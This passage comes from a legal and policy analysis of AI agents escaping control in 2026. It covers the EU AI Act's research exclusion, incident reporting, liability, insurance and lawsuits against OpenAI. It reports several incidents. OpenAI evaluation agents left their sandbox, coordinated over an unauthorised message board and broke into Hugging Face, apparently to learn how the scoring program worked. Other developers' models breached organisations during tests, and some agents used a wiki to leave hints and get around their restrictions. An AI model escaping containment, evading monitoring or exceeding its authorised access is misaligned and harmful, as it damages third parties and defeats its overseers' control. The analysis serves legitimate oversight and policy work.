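Whether drift is "untraceable" depends on the system. The refund agent's drift is fairly easy to trace, because one agent keeps one memory and makes one kind of decision. When several agents exchange information and use tools that themselves change, replaying old cases may not reproduce what happened. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents and found that it does not progress steadily, so a check every few months might miss a sudden shift. They also report that there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating such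 groups. Providers therefore do not yet know how to produce the evidence the Act would require for these agents.

### Change plans for medical devices

Since December 2022, a US statute has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes to the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

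The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices with AI recommends that manufacturers use their plan to describe each change they intend to make, set out how they will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan could specify the scans on which it will test each new version and the share of strokes the software must detect, and forbid the release of any version that falls short.

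Article 43(4) is based on a similar idea, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, which removes much of the temptation to describe future changes vaguely. Under the AI Act, only the minority of providers who need a notified body face a comparable check.

The American system is weaker evidence that a regulator can approve a product that changes by itself. In the stroke example, the manufacturer tests each new version before doctors use it, and that version stays fixed while in use. When the FDA first discussed the idea in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised so far typically had "locked" algorithms, which do not change in use. Its later guidance also allows for automatic updates, but a plan must still specify the changes and how the manufacturer will check them.

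The refund provider could copy the method by freezing the agent's memory. New notes would go into a separate store, and every three months the provider would test an updated memory on the original claims before releasing it. The agent would adapt more slowly to new kinds of fraud, but the provider would know which memory it was using and could restore the previous one if the new version started refusing refunds to honest customers.

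## Whether the duties apply before a model is on the market

Product law normally begins to apply when a company puts something on the market. The shop had already bought the refund agent when its memory changed, so there was a product to which the AI Act's rules on product changes could apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, and one of the two models behind them was not on sale. If the AI Act's duties on the most capable models also begin only when a model is put on the market, they may miss some of the most serious cases of loss of control so far.

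### The Hugging Face intrusion

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, and on a powerful unreleased model. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

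The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Mondaq, Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to some service credentials. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only from this announcement. According to its August report, OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out, and it said so publicly the next day.

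METR, the non-profit that tests advanced models, published a review on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

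Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and nobody was hurt. The damage makes the incident a Deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. But the agents acted outside OpenAI's authority for days without OpenAI knowing, which is more worrying than the financial harm.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Soares writes that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

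In one earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act requires for this incident.

A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident on a German website but would not say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative site for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents from 11 May to 2 July. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site. Four cybersecurity researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages, which they attributed to 3,103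 agents.

The wiki is a more convenient case for European regulators than Hugging Face because the affected site was German, while Hugging Face is based in the United States.

### What Article 2(8) excludes

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until the system or model is on the market or in service. The reason is that a laboratory may build dozens of prototypes and abandon most of them, and it could hardly carry out a conformity assessment for each.

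The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies. An example would be a hospital trying out a system for prioritising emergency patients during one month of real admissions.

OpenAI had planned a test with no contact with the outside world, so its agents' escape is a poor fit for the definition of testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test that reaches another company's servers is taking place in real-world conditions, whatever the tester planned. That is a sensible argument about risk, but it stretches a definition that lawmakers wrote for deliberate trials.

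Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, read the exclusion broadly. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes their warning that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Benifei has also argued that the AI Office has strong enough powers, but the powers he described to Soares were for models "placed on the EU market". His two positions are compatible if the gap in the rules is in the period before a model reaches the market.

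### How the Commission's reading can fit the exclusion

The Commission maintains that the duties for the most capable models apply from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. This can be consistent with Article 2(8) if the duties attach to models that eventually reach the market and then cover their earlier development.

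Suppose a company trains a model in January, tests it in June and starts selling it in Europe in September. The June tests fall under the exclusion. But Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate risks from the model's development as well as its use. In September the company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of the June tests, which it could not do if it had taken no precautions at the time. A company that intends to sell a model therefore has to act from the start as if the duties applied.

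If the company abandons the model in August without selling it, the duties never apply, and on this reading the Act does not cover the June tests. A laboratory that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers would be in the same position, unless the rules on internal use apply.

The deadline for notifying the Commission of a model also gives some support to the view that the duties apply before the model is on the market. The provider has two weeks from when the model passes the computing threshold or from when the provider learns that it will. This usually happens during training, so lawmakers seem to have expected some contact with regulators before release.

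Commission officials have described the reach of the duties slightly differently. Regnier told AFP, in an article published by The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a more cautious Commission official, who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

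The difference matters for prevention. If the duties start at pre-training, OpenAI had to consider before the evaluation whether its sandbox was secure enough. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, the Commission has no basis to demand a better sandbox until the existing one has failed. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is closer to the view that the duties start at pre-training.

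The official's version also has little support in the text. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model is on the market or in service, and an escape does not place it on the market or put it into service. The lawyers whose views Constantin reports think the exclusion exempts testing from the Act entirely. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

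Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not yet agree on how the AI Office may use its powers on a model that a company is still testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A model that is not yet on the market or in service but has interacted with real systems does not fit this scheme, and using the powers against it "raises complex interpretive questions".

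Gori sees a related problem in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He considers it an open question whether a developer can simply say it did not want the escape to happen, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

### Recital 97 and internal use

Companies test unreleased models and also use them in their own work. Arnold and Llerena expect that leading developers will be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that the models they use internally will mostly be more capable than the public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

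According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. This exemption would cover a model that plans the company's canteen menus, but not one that ranks its job applicants, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights.

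The recital then sets a stricter rule for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. They should always be subject to the relevant duties because they could do so much harm. Read alone, this rule would bring even the canteen planner under Article 55 if it ran on such a model. But the recital also excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and the Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion.

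Whether the duties apply therefore depends largely on what counts as research. OpenAI's July evaluation was clearly testing. If a developer also uses an unreleased model to answer customers' support requests, the model no longer serves only research, and the recital suggests that the duties apply. The hardest case is a company that sets thousands of agents to work on its next model. The company could call this research, even though the agents might have access to its most sensitive code and computing equipment. The exclusion may well cover this work, although loss of control there could do great damage.

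Even where the recital supports applying the duties, it cannot create them, so a court would have to fit internal use into one of the Act's own terms. *Putting into service* includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the Union, so a company using an agent at its Dublin office might meet the definition, but one using it only in San Francisco probably would not. The term also applies to systems rather than models.

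### Whether a provider must report an escape

Whether the reporting duty in Article 55 covers an escape depends partly on the harm, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

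The theft of credentials from a software platform does not obviously belong on this list. According to Mondaq's commentary, written while Hugging Face was still assessing the damage, whether the intrusion qualified would depend on the consequences.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. If the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI's first report on Hugging Face would have been due by 25 July. Signatories have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed.

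OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose experts serve in a personal capacity, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*.

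The Act's wording suggests at least one way a similar incident could fall outside the reporting duty. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so Article 2(8) did not exclude the tests involving it. If all the agents had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the whole exercise was testing before release and therefore excluded. The duty to report the same intrusion at Hugging Face might then have depended on which model the researchers had chosen.

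OpenAI could similarly argue that a version of Sol without filters was not the product it sold. This argument seems weak if the underlying model was the same, because Article 55 applies to the model, and the filters are protections added around it. With about 700 agents cooperating, it would also be difficult to attribute the harm to one model alone.

The Code partly closes this gap. Its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, as act legal points out, so signatories have also promised to report incidents that occur before release. But a promise in a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If Article 2(8) excludes an incident, the Commission would struggle to fine a provider for not reporting it.

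The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2026. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot punish it for missing a deadline before August 2026. The Commission might answer that if the report was still missing then, the breach was continuing.

### Who knows about an incident first

A reporting duty on the developer works only if the developer knows what its agents have done. In July, the victim knew about the incident before the developer did. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents. Researchers discovered the use of DseWiki by reading the site's edits.

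*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It recommends collecting reports from several groups when knowledge about incidents is spread among them. In American aviation, for example, at least ten other systems supplement the main database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and one study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions are eventually reported. If the AI Office invited reports from companies such as Hugging Face, it would not have to wait for the developer to notice an incident.

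Victims in Europe already have some reporting duties, whether or not the model that attacked them is on the market. Mondaq notes that a company must normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours, and that EU cybersecurity law requires some organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours. But these reports go to data protection and cybersecurity authorities and mostly concern the victim's security rather than the developer's.

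Wei and Heim also distinguish *harm events* from *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. An agent that leaves its sandbox but goes no further than the next security barrier is a near miss. Under the Code, the final report on a serious incident includes data on any connected near misses, so a near miss that never leads to a serious incident may go unreported.

Extending the duty to near misses would have a drawback. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the fear of a fine discourages reporting. The AI Office has both tasks. According to act legal, the Commission has clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report could still lead to an investigation. A company that is unsure whether the duty covers an unreleased model therefore has a reason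 to decide that it does not.

### Reporting laws in the United States

Much of the European dispute over placing on the market does not arise under American state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. None of the definition's four categories depends on whether the developer has released the model.

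Arnold and Llerena nevertheless conclude that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four categories apply only after harm has occurred, such as bodily injury or damage of more than a billion dollars. One of these covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically harmed at Hugging Face.

The fourth category does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July incident clearly met all of these conditions:

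| Condition | Reason it might be met | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | The agents got around restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding it |
| Not an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing cyber skills in a closed environment, not looking for an attack on a real company | The attack still happened during an evaluation of offensive skills |
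| Materially increased risk of catastrophe | Autonomous hacking raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions | Many improvements in capability do the same, and the harm was limited |

METR's later review, which is relevant to the first row, describes a secret message board used by agents that were supposed to be isolated. This looks more like evasion of monitoring than anything known in July, although using an unauthorised channel is not necessarily deception.

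Arnold and Llerena object that the laws make developers establish difficult facts before they have to report, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose failures of safety and security. A developer busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. They also favour regular reports on models that are not public. METR has supported this approach because it removes the temptation to rush assessments just before a launch.

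The US state laws are also weak on the content of incident reports, requiring little more than the date and a brief summary. European reports must be far more detailed, but a developer may be able to argue that the duty to report does not apply to an unreleased model. In the United States, whether the model has been released matters less, but a developer can argue that too few people were hurt for the duty to apply.

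### Withdrawing a model that nobody has bought

Recall and withdrawal are two of the AI Office's strongest powers, but they have little effect on a model that never went on sale, because there is nothing to bring back and no supply to stop.

A restriction could still keep such a model off the European market. This would matter to a company that hoped to sell the model, but much less to one that used it mainly for its own research. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September without any order from a regulator. A European ban on selling the model would have added little to that decision, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the model on its own computers.

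An order to cut the model's internet access, the kind of measure Pandit has in mind, would be more useful. But the evaluation required before such an order is also possible only for general-purpose models as the Act defines them. If the research exclusion keeps an unreleased model outside that definition, it obstructs both the evaluation and the order.

In practice the Commission has more influence over companies such as OpenAI than this suggests, because they sell other models in the EU. It can investigate how a company handled a released model that took part in an incident, and base any fine on the company's worldwide turnover. It would have much less influence over a developer that sold nothing in the EU.

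### Proposals and decisions since October 2026

On 16 November the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisers issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They call safety and security absolute prerequisites for both developing and deploying AI, and want Europe to be able to evaluate systems independently of the companies that make them. They also recommend incident reporting and learning from near misses, and call for stronger testing and human oversight for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". A company that lets agents run its own research has arguably deployed them in the ordinary sense of the word, but the AI Act's duties depend on narrower terms, which the advisers' recommendations do not change.

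Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports on a voluntary, French-led declaration that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft endorsed in November, along with Japan, Norway and other countries. It provides for early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". This wording refers to incidents rather than products, so it could include escapes by unreleased models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, supports the declaration's contents but expects them to fail without regulators to follow up.

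By early December the Commission had taken no formal decision on any of the summer's incidents. The Scientific Panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. If the Commission opens the proceedings that Bloomberg expects, the companies will have a reason to invoke Article 2(8), and the Commission will have to settle on one position on when the duties begin.

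## Whether liability can deter or pay for the largest harms

American liability law applies regardless of when a company places a model on the market, so a California court can hear a claim about agents that escaped from a test. Supporters of liability also expect developers to take precautions to avoid paying damages, without a regulator having to choose those precautions.

### Why a company that pays for all the harm takes enough care

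The argument for liability comes from economics. If a more secure sandbox costs $2 million and reduces the expected harm to other people by $5 million, a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes gains $3 million by buying it. If the sandbox cost $8 million, the developer would not buy it, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The developer's interest matches everyone else's, and no official has to know what a sandbox costs. Weil adds that strict liability encourages developers to look for the cheapest ways to reduce risk.

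The argument fails if the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm. If victims recover a fifth of their losses, because they cannot prove fault or do not sue, the $2 million sandbox saves the developer only $1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

Hugging Face is one victim that has not sued. Its head, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to such attacks, but that his company would not take legal action for now, AFP reported in August. Weil points out that the practical obstacles to a lawsuit were unusually low because OpenAI had identified itself, described in writing how it had weakened the models' safeguards, and could afford to pay. Much of the AI industry shares its models through Hugging Face, which may make the company reluctant to sue a leading developer. Victims with less money and less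 evidence will probably sue even less often.

### An illustration: a harm ten times a company's assets

Better evidence rules could help more victims recover their losses, but they would not help if the harm exceeded everything the company owned. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

The following figures are hypothetical. A developer has assets of $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of its agents causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected payment is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. Other people bear the remaining $900 million. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the risk:

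| Yearly amount | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's expected payment | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Gap | $900 million | $450 million | $450 million |

For society, the precaution is clearly worth its cost, but the developer would spend $200 million to save $50 million. Liability also gives the developer no reason to make such a disaster smaller, because its expected payment would be the same whether the damage was $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

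Negligence can sometimes work better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose the precaution cost only $80 million. Under strict liability, it would still save the developer just $50 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, buying it would remove the developer's liability altogether and save $100 million, so the developer would buy it. But this works only if a court can identify the right precaution, which Weil doubts.

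The assumed assets are realistic. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Its owners could lose more than that, because in a bankruptcy, victims could claim the business as well as the cash. Investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But that value depends on customers continuing to buy AI, and it might collapse after a disaster.

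A Strict loss of control would leave nobody to collect a judgment, so the expected payment would be zero, however much money or insurance the developer had. Liability would therefore add nothing to the reason the people who run the company already have to be careful, which is that they would suffer too.

### Punitive damages for smaller cases

In 2024 Weil proposed that courts use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's actual loss, to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe, while the developers still have the money. If a company's AI agents caused a small harm that revealed a risk of a much larger one, the court would scale the punitive damages to the part of that risk that no insurance could cover.

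In the illustration, the gap is $900 million a year. The court would have to add that amount to the victim's compensation if one revealing case reached judgment each year, or $9 billion if one did so only every ten years. For a victim who had lost $5 million, $9 billion would be 1,800 times the actual loss.

The United States Supreme Court would probably not allow such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, which would limit this one to around $45 million. California courts also require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Legislatures could relax that requirement, but not the constitutional limit. Most courts in continental Europe do not award punitive damages.

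The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and changing the estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would cut the award to a tenth. Weil concedes that the wider risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small, since the models seemed to be seeking only the benchmark answers. But he notes that this narrow aim was the only safeguard left after OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and they had escaped. The method also works only if a small incident reveals the danger and a victim is willing to sue.

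### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, starting when they use a model internally or perhaps earlier. Insurance can pay victims more than the developer owns, and an insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to take more care.

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains the second effect with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner gains nothing from the neighbours' safety and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain, because it pays fewer claims when a fire doesn't spread. The post argues that insurance makes people more careful when they would otherwise have too little reason to be, and the developer in the illustration is in that position.

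Suppose the law required that developer to carry $400 billion of insurance in addition to its own $100 billion. The insurer would have to charge at least $400 million a year to cover the expected claims. If the $200 million precaution halved the risk and the insurer lowered the premium to match, the developer would save $250 million in premiums and expected payments. It would then take the precaution, but half of a $1 trillion loss would still be unpaid.

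No insurer offers anything close to this. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company may also be unable to insure some of its liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list remote risks in such filings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits by investors, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is and better evidence of what a leading developer thinks it can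 insure.

Insurers are also limiting what ordinary policies cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that counted 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley goes further, excluding any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Most of these policies cover companies that use AI, so the exclusions are only indirect evidence about insurance for developers of the largest models.

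Some insurers are instead adding cover for AI. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It would cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. Several cyber insurers now expressly cover AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also describes a loss that involved no intruder, although cyber policies are usually written on the assumption that there is one. An agent used valid credentials to delete a software company's production databases in nine seconds.

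Large harms are hard to insure mainly because many losses can happen at once. Insurers can pay for one burnt house because thousands of others did not burn. But if thousands of companies run agents on the same model, a single fault could affect them all on the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

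Insurers also need to know which precautions reduce the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on one for aviation. This would help with frequent, small failures but could hardly provide enough data to price a catastrophe that has never occurred.

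Insurance may compensate victims without making the developer pay. The law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), expects that a typical cyber policy could cover the victim of an autonomous attack, while the policy of the company behind the agent may well not pay out. The victim's own premiums would then fund the compensation. Insurance payouts could still lead to more lawsuits, because an insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, and it has less reason than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

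### What nuclear liability law shows

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires the operator of a large reactor site to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a common pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. After the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

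Leading AI developers could form a similar pool. If six of them each promised to pay up to $50 billion after an accident, victims could claim up to $300 billion, three times the assets of the developer in the illustration. Each member would also have a reason to watch the others. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation probably motivated them as much as the pool did.

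The nuclear industry has shown that a dangerous industry can operate for decades with compulsory insurance and shared liability. But no accident has ever drawn on the American industry's shared pool, so its ability to pay for a catastrophe is untested. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of cover.

When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, liable without limit and regardless of fault, but required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of financial cover. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, and TEPCO could pay only because the state financed it. Unlimited liability also had not made the company careful enough. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach far above the site's defences, but TEPCO had not raised them by the time of the accident.

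Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models because the state licenses each one, nobody can copy one to another country overnight, and engineers have decades of data on how reactors fail. Strict licensing and inspection have accompanied nuclear liability from the start, so the industry's safety record cannot show what liability would achieve alone.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the July attack came from a non-profit whose computers the agents had not accessed. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST alleges violations of California's computer-crime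 law and Unfair Competition Law. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST has the difficult task of proving both that the attack harmed it and that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer-crime law requires. To show harm, it relies on the resources it diverted to informing regulators and the public. This argument has a reasonable chance because California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable harm under the Unfair Competition Law in 2023. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but AB 316 does not establish what OpenAI knew.

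California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit in the same court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order stopped. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI objects that he is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

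Much of the dispute will concern whether the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answers that it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, a month before the attack. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew of this break-in or similar ones at the time, the company will find it hard to argue that it could not have expected the attack.

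Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Whether they would deter OpenAI depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, which is too little to matter to a company of its size. If the court instead counted each of a million users misled by the company's safety promises, the total would be $2.5 billion.

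Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs in all three suits ask for court orders, and none asks for compensation for Hugging Face. This partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a judge can order a company to secure its test environment before the company causes a harm it could not pay for. But the judge then has to decide which safeguards are adequate, a decision that liability was supposed to leave to the developer.

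### Agents with no identifiable owner

California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, asks what would happen if an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet only it controlled. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, accepts that nobody has documented such an agent but argues that existing technology would allow one.

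Even if an agent had no owner, someone would have trained its model, someone would have launched it, and a company would be renting out the server it runs on. The rule that Weil supports could make the model's developer liable even after the person who launched the agent had disappeared. The rule would work less well if the agent ran on a freely downloadable model that several strangers had modified, or if the developer had gone out of business. A common fund could pay the victims in such cases, but it would not deter anyone.

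A more immediate problem is that victims may be unable to find out who owns the agents that harmed them. Weil writes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack but learned whose agents were responsible only because OpenAI told it. A less forthcoming developer might have said nothing, leaving Hugging Face with nobody to sue.

In November the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, which is meant to let people check who is behind an agent, much as certificates do for websites. It could help trace agents whose operators register them. An agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to be registered, so investigators would need other evidence, such as the developer's logs.

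### What a first judgment could settle

A judgment in the California case could clarify how AB 316 works in practice, and whether a developer should have foreseen that its agents would escape. If the judge ordered specific safeguards, other developers would learn what at least one court expects of a test environment. The order would bind only OpenAI, and a trial court's reasoning does not bind other judges. A published appellate decision would bind trial courts throughout California, but not those in other states or in Europe.

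If OpenAI won because the state could not show that its precautions were unreasonable, supporters of strict liability could cite the case as an example of the difficulty Weil describes. If OpenAI lost, Hugging Face would still need its own claim to recover its clean-up costs. Either way, the case could not show whether liability deters a company from risking damage it could not pay for, because the July attack did limited damage that OpenAI could afford to pay for.

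Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand OpenAI's internal records. But the parties may settle before trial, which could keep much of that evidence private and leave the legal questions undecided.
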